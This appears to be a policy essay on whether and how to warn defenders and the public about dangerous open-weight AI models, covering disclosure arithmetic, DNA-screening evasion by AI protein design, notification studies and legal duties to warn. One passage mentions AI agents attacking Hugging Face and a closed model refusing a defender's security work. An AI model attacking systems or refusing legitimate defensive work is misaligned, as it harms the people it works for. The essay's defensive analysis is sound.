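The most reassuring difference between AI models and software flaws is that people already know about many models before a warning. Arora and colleagues model the number of attacks as N × m × k, where N is the number of potential attackers, m is the fraction who know about the flaw, and k is the number of attacks made by each attacker who knows. Publication raises m, but it should raise it less when many people already know about the model.

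The same formula puts a ceiling on the newcomer share (g). If a warning informed every potential attacker, the number who knew would grow from m × N to N, so g could be at most

(1 − m) / m.

If 1% of potential attackers already know about a model, a public warning could increase the number who know by up to a hundredfold. If half already know, the number could at most double, and if 90% know, it could rise by at most 11%. The very large increases that Bilge and Dumitras found are therefore possible for a secret flaw or an obscure model, but not for a model that most attackers already know about.

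The ceiling assumes that the warning doesn't make anyone want to attack who didn't already, and that people who learn about the model from the warning are as likely to use it as those who already knew about it. Attacks could exceed the ceiling if the warning convinces people who had dismissed the model that it works.

A warning about a model is riskier than a security advisory mainly because defenders can't patch someone else's copy of a model. A patch makes a flaw less useful to every attacker, and attacks eventually fade, but people who take up a model because of a warning can keep using it. If early disclosure of a flaw doubles weekly attacks from 10 to 20 but shortens the period of attacks from 20 weeks to 10, the total is still 200, which is the pattern Mitra and Ransbotham found. If a warning about a model doubled weekly attacks and nothing shortened the period, the total would double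 too.

A capable hacking model can also help an attacker look for flaws in many programs, whereas a flaw in a printing program exposes only the organisations that use that program. When defenders fix one flaw, the attacker can try another. So each new attacker who learns about a model may do more harm than one who learns about a single flaw.

The risk also depends on what a warning reveals. A security advisory or its patch can show attackers where the flaw is, and AI makes that information easier to use. A warning about a model can list the kinds of tasks the model does well without describing an attack. This makes it safer than a security advisory, but by less than it seems, because attackers can get much of the missing method from the model.

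Warnings about AI models often lack the specific instructions that security advisories usually give. CISA, for example, won't list a flaw unless it has a clear remedy. The defensive gain (d) from a warning that a model is "dangerous" could be close to zero unless it leads someone to write or install patches.

Patching can also discourage attackers. In Arora and colleagues' formula, attackers go ahead only if they expect to gain more than they put into the attack, so some give up as more computers are patched. The break-even rule includes the lower chance of success but not this deterrent. The deterrent is probably weaker against people with a capable model, who can easily switch to another target.

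These studies suggest that g can be large when few attackers know about the danger, and that d depends on whether defenders can protect against it and do so in time. None of them estimates g or d for an open model.

Slow defences matter less when the danger lasts a long time. Suppose a warning eventually cuts attackers' success rate by 20%, but defenders get no benefit for the first 43 days, the median in Verizon's report. If attackers would use a flaw steadily for 60 days, the average reduction over that period is only about 6%. If they would use a model steadily for a year, it is about 18%. The reduction falls to about 15% if attackers switch to a stronger open model after six months, though patches installed by then would also hinder attackers using the new model.

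## Can defenders be told quietly instead?

Nobody can repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A private warning about the model is therefore useful mainly to people who protect its possible targets, such as the maintainers of a program it can attack or a company that makes DNA to order.

Warning these defenders quietly can give them a head start, because it attracts no new attackers until the warning leaks or someone else publishes the same finding. But they can use the head start only if the warning reaches them and contains something they can act on.

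### Who could act on a private warning

| Recipient | What it can do | Intake for reports on AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CERTs | Find the makers of affected software and coordinate patches | Yes, for flaws in software, including AI software |
| Software maintainers | Patch their own programs | Only for flaws in those programs |
| Industry sharing centres | Warn members and share signs of an attack | For members, as part of general threat reporting |
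| CAISI and AISI | Test the model and brief other agencies | Contacts for developers, but no known public form |
| Model hosts | Delete or hide their copies | Yes, at the largest host |
| DNA synthesis companies | Check orders and customers | No known formal route |
| IBBIS, a biosecurity body | Spread better screening methods | No known formal route |
| Health agencies | Prepare tests, treatments and vaccines | For outbreaks, not models |

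Hosts have the clearest process for complaints about other people's models, but they can at most remove their own copies. Some of the recipients who could do more have no formal way to receive reports.

CERTs are good at finding the people who can repair a program. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for decades. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021) analysed data on 434,000 emails that passed through it since 1993. CERT/CC may decline a report, depending mainly on how severe and widespread the flaw is and whether CERT/CC can add anything. It also advises people to contact the software's maker before going public.

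This process works for specific flaws that a model has found, but not for a report that the model is good at breaking into computers, because such a report doesn't identify a single flaw to patch. Instead of giving one warning about the model, a finder can report each flaw to the maintainers of the affected software, as Z.ai said it was doing for 269 projects. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to run the model and check each result before reporting it.

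Banking, health care and other industries also run information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which pass threat reports among their members. A health-sector ISAC could tell hospitals which systems to patch first without making a public statement, but its advice wouldn't reach clinics that aren't members.

CAISI and AISI can test a model themselves and tell other parts of government what they find. But both also publish assessments, so a private report to either institute could lead to a public ranking. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the model's weights came out.

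A quiet warning about biological dangers would probably be most useful to DNA synthesis companies, many of which belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. IBBIS (the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science) works on shared screening standards and tools. A researcher without a formal reporting route can contact both organisations directly.

Health agencies can do less with a private warning. They can improve disease surveillance, buy treatments and fund vaccines, but these measures often take months or years, and agencies can't tell which disease to prepare for from a report that a model helps with biology in general.

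### The 2024 plan for a central office

A proposal published in June 2024 for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities tried to solve the problem of whom to tell. A dual-use capability could cause serious harm but may also help defenders, such as skill at finding software flaws. The plan drew on interviews with 66 experts and was loosely based on how security researchers report flaws:

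1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally a US government office that can legally protect the people who report.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to the agency in charge of that type of risk. Cyber reports would go to CISA, for example, and biological ones to the health department.
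4. That agency convenes a working group of other agencies, companies and outside experts, which checks the finding and prepares defences.
5. The public learns about the capability only after defenders have had as much time as possible.

The office would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Three quarters of the money would pay for 15 staff. The budget covers sorting and forwarding reports, but not the patches, laboratory tests or vaccines that might follow.

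The estimate assumed that most early reports would come from the 5 to 10 companies developing the most advanced models. Open models make that assumption seem outdated. ThreatDown counted 822 new models labeled as having no safeguards in April 2026, and reporting every such model would use up the office's yearly capacity in about five weeks. The office would need to require that each report show an unusual capability, not just a missing safeguard.

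Open weights also make it harder for the plan to buy time, which is its main purpose. According to the proposal, misuse can be prevented before defences are ready only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't access a model that has it. Anyone can download an open model, so the plan depends on attackers not knowing what the model can do. If the model is obscure, they might not find out for months. But GLM-5.3's developer advertised the model's cyber skills at launch, so a confidential report could have kept very little from attackers, though it could still have helped defenders decide which systems to protect first.

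One of the proposal's two worked examples shows the same difficulty. In it, an AI tool for biological design becomes better at designing viruses, and its designs might get past the checks at DNA synthesis companies. Academic researchers discover this and report it to the developer, or directly to the coordinator if the developer doesn't pass it on. The coordinator alerts the health or defence department, which verifies the finding in a government laboratory. Agencies then work with DNA companies on better screening, explore using the tool to design vaccines, and ask the developer to restrict access.

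The proposal's summary calls this tool open-source, but in the example the researchers find the danger before release, when restricting access would still work. If the weights were already public, agencies would have to rely on screening, vaccines and monitoring.

### What exists now

Congress had not created the office by October 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the few existing measures the proposal could have built on, an executive order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report test results to the government.

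Industry has built part of the system itself. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities. No Chinese developer was a member. In 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. A White House plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, but it is unclear whether one was accepting reports by late 2026.

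An independent researcher who found a danger in a Chinese open model would still have no obvious single place to report it. According to the 2024 proposal, people without a trusted private way to report a danger may go public too early and alert attackers.

### The confidential alert to DNA companies

The best-documented success of warning defenders quietly was already under way when the proposal appeared. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a requested sequence resembles one for a dangerous protein. AI design tools, some of which anyone can download, can redesign such a protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original, though the protein might still work.

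In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, was preparing for an October workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. He, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker produced altered sequences for the toxin ricin and sent them to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

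They kept the details private while they worked with people from DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations. Some became co-authors, so the defenders helped to test the problem and write the patches. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that not all the screening tools had reliably detected the redesigned sequences. This is milder than The Tech's account, and suggests that some tools had done reasonably well before the patches.

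After the patches, the tools detected an average of 97% of the sequences that were more likely, based on computer analysis, to keep their original function. *Science* published the final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the workshop. The confidential period had ended after about 14 months, when the preprint described the problem and the patches. The publications still limited access to the most sensitive details.

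The 97% detection rate is an average across tools, so some may perform worse, and it excludes redesigned sequences that the analysis judged less likely to work. Even among the sequences it counts, 3% still got through. GlobalSpec reported that nobody knows how well the computer-designed proteins would work in the real world. The danger before the patches could therefore have been smaller than the detection failures suggest. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it remains hard to predict which new synthetic proteins will be dangerous.

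A patch also protects only orders that pass through patched software. The forum post *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* says that no country had enacted a law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders. The post is undated, but GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls for a requirement that doesn't yet exist. Some laboratory equipment can make a protein from a design without any outside company checking it. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that a 2023 executive order encouraged the makers of such equipment to screen their customers. If that was the order on AI, Trump had revoked it by the time the article appeared.

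This case suited quiet notification unusually well. There were few recipients, they had software they could improve, and their businesses depended on their customers' trust. The sender was a well-known company working with a famous scientist, so recipients had reason to read its messages. The alert also concerned a whole type of design tool, so better screening would help no matter which tool an attacker chose.

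There is no comparison case in which someone published the weakness immediately. Publication might have produced patches faster, as it does in software, but it would also have alerted anyone planning to order dangerous DNA. This case shows that defenders can prepare confidentially, but how many attacks the secrecy prevented, if any, is unknown.

### What private notices achieve

Most private notices go to people who weren't expecting them and don't know the sender. Several research teams have tested whether these people act on the notices. The tests involved software flaws and badly configured websites rather than AI models, but they are the best available evidence.

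Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt connections. It let attackers read a server's memory, which could contain passwords and secret keys. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues report in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that they later emailed the people responsible for servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed a randomly chosen half of these contacts on 28 April and the rest on 7 May.

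After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first half had started patching, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting for an email. The emails therefore led about 13 in every 100 contacts to start sooner than they otherwise would have. Durumeric and colleagues describe this as a 47% increase in patching. Both halves eventually reached about 57%, so more than four in ten contacts had apparently done nothing even after both rounds of emails.

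The emails probably protected fewer machines than these percentages suggest. A contact counted as having started patching if it fixed just one server on its list. The emails also excluded devices such as routers and printers, which made up over half the vulnerable machines, because many of their owners probably had no way to patch them.

Heartbleed was already world news by then, so the experiment measured what a private email adds to a public warning. All seventeen recipients who answered a survey had known about the flaw before the email. The email was useful because it listed the servers that were still vulnerable. A private message saying that an open model is dangerous could include such a list only if someone had used the model to check the recipient's systems.

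The public announcement seems to have prompted far more fixes than the emails. An estimated 24% to 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, and 11% still were two days after disclosure. If those estimates are right, 54% to 80% of the vulnerable sites had fixed the flaw by then. The comparison isn't fair, because the emails went to people who had ignored three weeks of news, and a few large companies had patched before the announcement. Still, the drop shows how quickly a public warning can work when it comes with a patch.

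Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a larger test in 2017, described in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018). They checked more than 24,000 websites for one of two problems. Some sites had accidentally exposed their source code, and others ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for building websites. The researchers emailed most of the owners but didn't try to notify a comparison group until the experiment had ended.

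| Problem | Fixed without a notice | Fixed after a notice | Reduction in vulnerable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed source code | 13% | 24% | About 13% |
| Outdated WordPress | 14% | About 17% | About 3% |

The last column compares the sites that remained vulnerable. For exposed source code, 87% of sites were still vulnerable without a notice and about 76% with one. If attackers picked sites at random, the notices would give a defensive gain (d) of about 0.13 for exposed source code but only about 0.03 for WordPress. Attackers who look for vulnerable sites would reduce the gain further. With a gain of 0.03, a leak that added 3% more attackers would cancel it.

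The emails mostly failed because recipients never viewed the full report. Among sites with exposed source code, Stock and colleagues could confirm an opened email for only 32% of one group, though the true figure was probably higher. Only about a quarter of those readers viewed the full report. Of the owners who viewed it, at least 72% in each group fixed their site. Among WordPress owners who viewed the report, only about a third did, perhaps because many of those sites had long been neglected.

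Making the emails look more trustworthy didn't help. Digitally signed messages led to slightly fewer fixes than plain ones for exposed source code, and a friendlier message without the technical details did worst. In the first round, 85% of emails to addresses beginning with "security@" bounced. Phone calls, letters and social media didn't look more promising for owners who had ignored the emails.

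Going through an intermediary may also make things worse. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared emails sent directly to network contacts with reports sent through national CERTs. Direct emails with full details worked best, but most recipients still did nothing, many who acted fixed only part of the problem, and repeat notices didn't help. Stock and colleagues later explained that many intermediaries, such as CERTs, had not forwarded the reports they received. The 2024 plan could fail the same way, because it depends on a coordinator forwarding every serious report.

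*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) concluded that no reliable notification channels existed. Since then, there has been some progress in reaching people, but less in getting them to act. Help Net Security's *Why vulnerability reports stall inside shared hosting companies* (2025) describes interviews with 24 web hosting companies. Most could be reached and knew what vulnerability notices were, but few notices led to fixes.

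All these notices described a specific problem on the recipients' own systems, and in most cases a fix existed. A private warning that a model has become better at attacks would give recipients a less definite threat to prepare for, so even fewer might respond. The DNA companies had a closer relationship with the people who warned them, and their case is a better guide to warning a small, known group.

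### When the recipient is a model host

In July 2025, journalists sent Hugging Face a private list of links. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* covered models for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. More than a week earlier, 404 Media had written about thousands of models of real people on the site, and those Transformer checked were still online. A Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer to report such content through the site or by email.

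Shortly before publishing its article, Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all the models it had reviewed. By 24 July, the company had removed only some of them. One that remained referred to an actress's appearance when she was 15. The most prolific uploaders still had their accounts, and Transformer quickly found many other models they had uploaded.

Neither the company nor Transformer gave totals, so the share removed is unknown. Some models may have stayed up because moderators disagreed about the rules, but that is hard to believe of models with openly sexual descriptions of real people. The company also knew an article was coming. A private report from an ordinary user puts less pressure on a host, so it might achieve less.

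The case also shows how quiet notification and public exposure can work together. Only the host received the links, while the public learned that the problem existed. Readers could pressure the company without getting a list of the models, though the article did mention a public search tool that could find them.

### Leaks and unequal warnings

Large companies tend to hear first when a flaw is disclosed privately, as they did with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. A Google employee found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had received a private warning by 31 March. Google didn't notify the team that maintained OpenSSL until 1 April.

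Akamai, another large internet company, learned of the flaw by 4 April, and Facebook also knew in advance. Red Hat, Debian and some other makers of Linux, an operating system used on many servers, heard less than 24 hours before the announcement. The makers of Ubuntu, another popular version of Linux, and the equipment makers Cisco and Juniper found out when the public did. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites had been vulnerable.

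There was a case for telling large companies early, because each one protects many people at once. But the order in which companies were told seems to have depended partly on personal contacts, since Durumeric and colleagues write that news spread privately among "inner tech circles". People who depended on a company outside those circles had no head start. Whether a finder owes them a warning is a separate question.

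The secrecy lasted 17 days and ended partly because someone else found the flaw. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, discovered it independently on 2 April and told Finland's national cybersecurity centre. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups knew about the flaw, it decided to release the patch. A second group could easily discover an open model's dangers too, because any evaluator can download the model and run similar tests.

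Durumeric and colleagues checked the records of four networks and found no sign of attacks before the announcement, so there is no evidence that the early warnings helped attackers. But the four networks are a tiny part of the internet, and a careful attacker who secretly knew of the flaw might have avoided broad scans. The first attack they saw came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By the end of April, 692 sources had tried to exploit the flaw, though many of those attempts came from services that test whether a site is vulnerable.

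The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the warning before defenders were ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with 4 recipients and about 93% with 269, the number of projects Z.ai said it was notifying. The 1% is invented, and a notice about one flaw reveals much less than a notice about a whole model. Still, the calculation illustrates why confidentiality is easier with a few DNA companies than with the people who maintain the world's software.

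A finder can reduce this risk by telling each defender only what they need to know. The maintainer of a printing program, for example, needs to know about the flaw in that program, but not which model found it. A leak would then expose one flaw without advertising the model. This approach doesn't help defenders who need to know what the model can do in general, such as a hospital deciding how much to spend on security.

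Developers can be hard to reach too. Mindgard says Moonshot AI didn't respond to its private report. The people who alter a model are often anonymous. A developer's silence matters less than a software maker's would, but the original developer may know which tests revealed the danger and which safeguards failed, which could help defenders. A developer that responds can also delay its next release, as Z.ai did on its own initiative with GLM-5.3's weights.

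An unwilling developer can also misuse a private report. For example, an uploader who sells a model as a hacking tool could show buyers a private message confirming that it works. A finder has no reason to send such a person a report, because the host or the police could make better use of the information.

### Laws that require confidential reports

Four recent laws require companies to report some dangers to authorities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the largest AI models. The EU AI Act has similar rules for general-purpose models classed as posing a systemic risk. The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices.

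| Law | Reporting duty applies from | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving its own models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving its own models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents involving its own systemic-risk models | Without undue delay |
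| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | Flaws in its products that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours |

None of them requires a researcher who finds a danger in someone else's open model to tell anyone, though some let outsiders report voluntarily. They mostly require reports after something has gone wrong, such as an injury or an attack, but a quiet warning is best given before then.

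Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A researcher could use it to report another company's open model if the model was large enough to fall under the law and the danger counted as an incident. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so they can stay confidential. Many altered models would fall outside the law because the original models took less computing power to train than the law's threshold.

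Under the EU AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models must report incidents even if the models' weights are open. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model offered in the EU, even one made elsewhere, but the order can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. People who strip a model's safeguards mostly escape these duties, because under the Commission's guidelines someone who alters a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the change takes at least a third of the computing power used to make the original.

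The Act also created a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission's AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. They can send an alert about a third party's open model, even if no incident has happened. A researcher outside the panel would have to persuade its members to act.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to providing a channel for reporting dangerous hacking models, although its mandatory reports cover products rather than what a model can do. Anyone may voluntarily report a threat that could affect a product's security to a national computer security team or the EU's cybersecurity agency. A researcher who found that an open model could break into a common type of router could therefore report both the model and the flaw, whoever developed the model. The national teams may deal with companies' mandatory reports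 first.

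## Is there a duty to warn the public?

When laws require companies to report dangers, the reports mostly go to authorities, so the people at risk may never hear of the danger. The moral arguments for a duty to warn give good reasons to tell somebody, but they don't show that it must always be the public. Existing legal duties to warn mostly protect people whom the warner can identify, and few would bind an outside researcher who finds that someone else's model is dangerous.

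### The moral case

People can't protect themselves against a danger they haven't heard of. A family that knows criminals are using an open model to imitate voices can agree on a password for emergency calls, and a school that knows about a software flaw can install a patch. But people can't act on every warning. Parents can't vaccinate their children against a virus that doesn't exist yet, and a woman whose photographs are already online can do little about a model that turns them into pornography.

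A warning may also put these people in more danger by attracting attackers. A friend who tells a woman that a man plans to kill her helps her without endangering bystanders. But a public warning about an open model can make a hospital with good security staff safer while exposing a clinic with no security staff to new attackers, a risk the clinic's patients didn't agree to.

The break-even rule treats an attack prevented as making up for an attack caused. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and it is easy to adjust the rule for them. A warning prevents a fraction d of the original harm and adds g(1 − d) through newcomers, if they succeed as often as existing attackers. Suppose that harm caused by the warning counts w times as much as harm it prevents. The warning is then justified only if

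g < d / (w(1 − d)).

With a defensive gain of 0.20 and w set to 2, the limit on the newcomer share falls from 25% to 12.5%.

This stricter test suits an outside researcher, who did nothing to create the danger, better than it suits the developer. The developer contributed to any harm the model does by publishing its weights, so it can't claim to be a bystander if it keeps quiet.

Secrecy is also unfair to people without connections. Facebook and Cloudflare knew about Heartbleed before the public did, but the makers of Ubuntu did not. Telling everyone at once would have given them the same information, but not the same ability to act on it. Ransbotham and Mitra warned that immediate disclosure may hurt poorer groups more than richer ones. A private warning becomes more unfair the longer other people have to wait, so its unfairness is a better argument for keeping the secrecy short than for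 having none.

Publicity can also make companies and governments act. In June 2025 OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the press reported that employees had flagged her account, the Canadian government demanded changes and OpenAI promised to notify authorities about credible threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

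That case involved a closed model, whose developer could change how it handled every account. Publicity about an open model can change the next release or a host's rules, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Publicity can also push governments towards measures that don't help. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this would do nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

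### Legal duties to warn

Nobody designed the following duties for open-weight models, but they show what lawmakers and courts have required elsewhere.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's duty (California) | A therapist | The foreseeable victim of a patient | The therapist concludes, or should conclude, that the patient is seriously dangerous |
| Intelligence agencies' duty (US) | An intelligence agency | The intended victim or whoever protects them | Credible, specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping |
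| Maker's duty after sale (US) | A business that sells or distributes a product | People it can identify who probably don't know about the risk | A substantial risk, and a warning that people could receive and act on |
| Product alerts (EU) | Manufacturers and national authorities | Consumers | A dangerous consumer product |

The therapist's duty comes from a court case over a 1969 murder. According to the victim's parents, Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff's family, and about two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that her parents could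 sue the therapists for failing to take reasonable care to protect her.

The duty depended on the therapists' relationship with their patient. Without such a relationship, the common law generally doesn't require one person to warn another about a third person. The court called this rule morally questionable, but noted that a workable standard is hard to set when fifty people might all fail to help. It found that the police had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her.

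An outside researcher who tests an open model is in much the same position as one of those fifty people, since anyone else with a copy could run the same test. The developer usually doesn't know who is using its model. A host may know which account uploaded a file and perhaps which accounts downloaded it, but it can't see what people did with the file after downloading it.

The victim is usually unknown too. The *Tarasoff* court did not require the victim to be named, because a moment's thought may reveal who is in danger. Four years later, it considered the case of a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. The court held that the county had no duty to warn without a specific or readily identifiable victim, according to LexPlug's *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion,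 dissented, as the Supreme Court of California's *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) records. The possible victims of an engineered virus are even harder to identify than the children of one neighbourhood. The duty would apply more easily if a researcher found that a model could break into one company's routers.

Courts may soon decide whether a duty like the therapist's applies to an AI company. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting claim two OpenAI employees considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. In November 2026, its lawyers argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages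 mentioned the school. OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, and the judge is due to hear that request on 17 December.

Even if the families win, the ruling may have little effect on developers of open models. The families' claims rest on what OpenAI's staff saw in one person's account, but a developer can't see conversations with a model running on someone else's computer.

US intelligence agencies have a duty to warn that doesn't depend on any relationship with the attacker or victim. *Duty to Warn*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, covers threats to businesses and buildings as well as people, and lets the agency warn whoever is responsible for protecting the target. Officials must resolve doubts in favour of warning, unless there is a reason to waive the duty, such as a victim who already knows of the threat or a serious danger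 to intelligence sources. One senior officer confirms that the threat is credible and specific, and a different one should decide on any waiver. Victims cannot enforce the directive in court.

A finding that a model is good at hacking wouldn't trigger this duty, because it doesn't reveal an impending attack on anyone and the directive covers only threats to life, safety or liberty. If an intelligence agency had evidence that someone was using a model to plan a killing at a particular hospital, that probably would trigger it. The directive doesn't bind developers, hosts or outside researchers. The most useful part of it for them is the practice of removing sources and methods from a warning before passing it to the people who need it.

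American product law comes closer to covering developers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of legal rules that US courts often consult, describes when a seller should warn people about a product's risks after selling it. The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the burden of warning people. The seller must also be able to identify people who probably don't know about the risk and reach them with a warning they can act on. For a dangerous open model, these conditions would favour contacting software maintainers or DNA companies over issuing a general alarm.

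It is uncertain whether courts would treat free model weights as a product. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a static, tangible product. Downloaded weights are static but not tangible, so only the point about tangibility would help the developer of an open model. A host might count as a distributor, though it could reply that it only stores other people's files. A researcher who hasn't distributed anything would have no duty to warn under this rule.

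Under a related rule, which may fit developers even better, someone who does something and later realises that it has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. The *Tarasoff* court mentioned this rule when considering the police, but saw no facts to which it could apply. A developer that discovers a danger after publishing the weights is in roughly that position, and so is a person who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result. However, reasonable care needn't mean a public announcement, especially if one would increase the risk.

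EU product rules require manufacturers to inform authorities and consumers when they find that a consumer product is dangerous. National authorities share alerts about serious risks, and the European Commission publishes them on its Safety Gate website. An alert about a toaster that catches fire works because its owners want to avoid a fire. But some owners of a dangerous open model want it because it is dangerous, and the people at risk may not own it.

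It is also unclear whether model weights count as a product under these rules. If they do, the duty would fall mainly on a developer that supplies them commercially. A host would have duties only if it qualified as a distributor or an online marketplace, and an outside researcher would have none.

### Do warnings serve the warner?

Companies that sell closed models can gain from making people afraid of open ones. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) that open models have almost caught up with closed ones and that companies selling closed models have responded by lobbying against them. He thinks a meaningful fraction of AI safety work is now aimed at "stoking fears to pursue regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies asking for them.

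His example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, whose security team turned to an open model, GLM-5.2, after a closed one refused to help. The team ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers, so no passwords or other sensitive data went to an outside company. This is good evidence that an open model can help a defender, but it doesn't show that a warning about such a model would be false or would have stopped Hugging Face from using it.

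Many companies share Ng's view of open models. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 77 signatories on 27 July, according to PPC Land. It had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose banning such models and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

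A duty to warn is compatible with most of the letter, since a warning prohibits nothing. The signatories argue that open models can be safer because many outsiders can examine them and find vulnerabilities. This argument supports a duty to warn, because the benefit depends on the outsiders telling somebody what they find. The phrase "demonstrated harms" is harder to reconcile with an early warning. If it means harm to real victims, a warning about a biological weapon would come too late. But a controlled test can demonstrate a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

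The signatories also have interests. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models, and describes the group as "a coalition of interests". Google and OpenAI signed although they mostly offer closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Less than a month later, OpenAI's president warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills. A company's business model therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will say about open weights.

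Amodei, whose company did not sign, denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban on open models to protect its business. The denial proves little, because a company that wanted protection would probably deny it too. His argument is easier to assess. He doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defences take years. He proposes mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to find out which are dangerous, and the results could prove him wrong.

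Groups that don't sell closed models, including AISI, CAISI, and Casper and colleagues, have also found evidence of the danger. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. A wish to protect sales of closed models can't explain all these findings, though there may be other motives. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and alarming results can bring researchers attention and funding.

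A company can best support its warning by having an evaluator with nothing to gain from the result repeat its test. It can show that evaluator, in confidence, any details that are too dangerous to publish. It should also run the same test on its own models, as Anthropic did when it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, and publish any results that make the danger look smaller. A warning from a model's own developer could drive customers away, which might make it more believable, but skill at hacking can also be a selling point, as it was for Z.ai.

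### The cost of false alarms

A legal duty to warn can encourage people to warn too often. Professional bodies told the *Tarasoff* court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority still considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save.

Justice Clark, dissenting, cited an estimate that psychiatric hospitals confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act. He argued that therapists who feared lawsuits would now issue warnings or confine patients whenever they were in doubt, and that the damage to treatment would cause more violence than the warnings prevented. The majority doubted similar predictions about treatment, and neither side had data on what the new duty would do. Still, a developer that could be sued for failing to warn but not for warning needlessly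 would have the same incentive to warn when in doubt.

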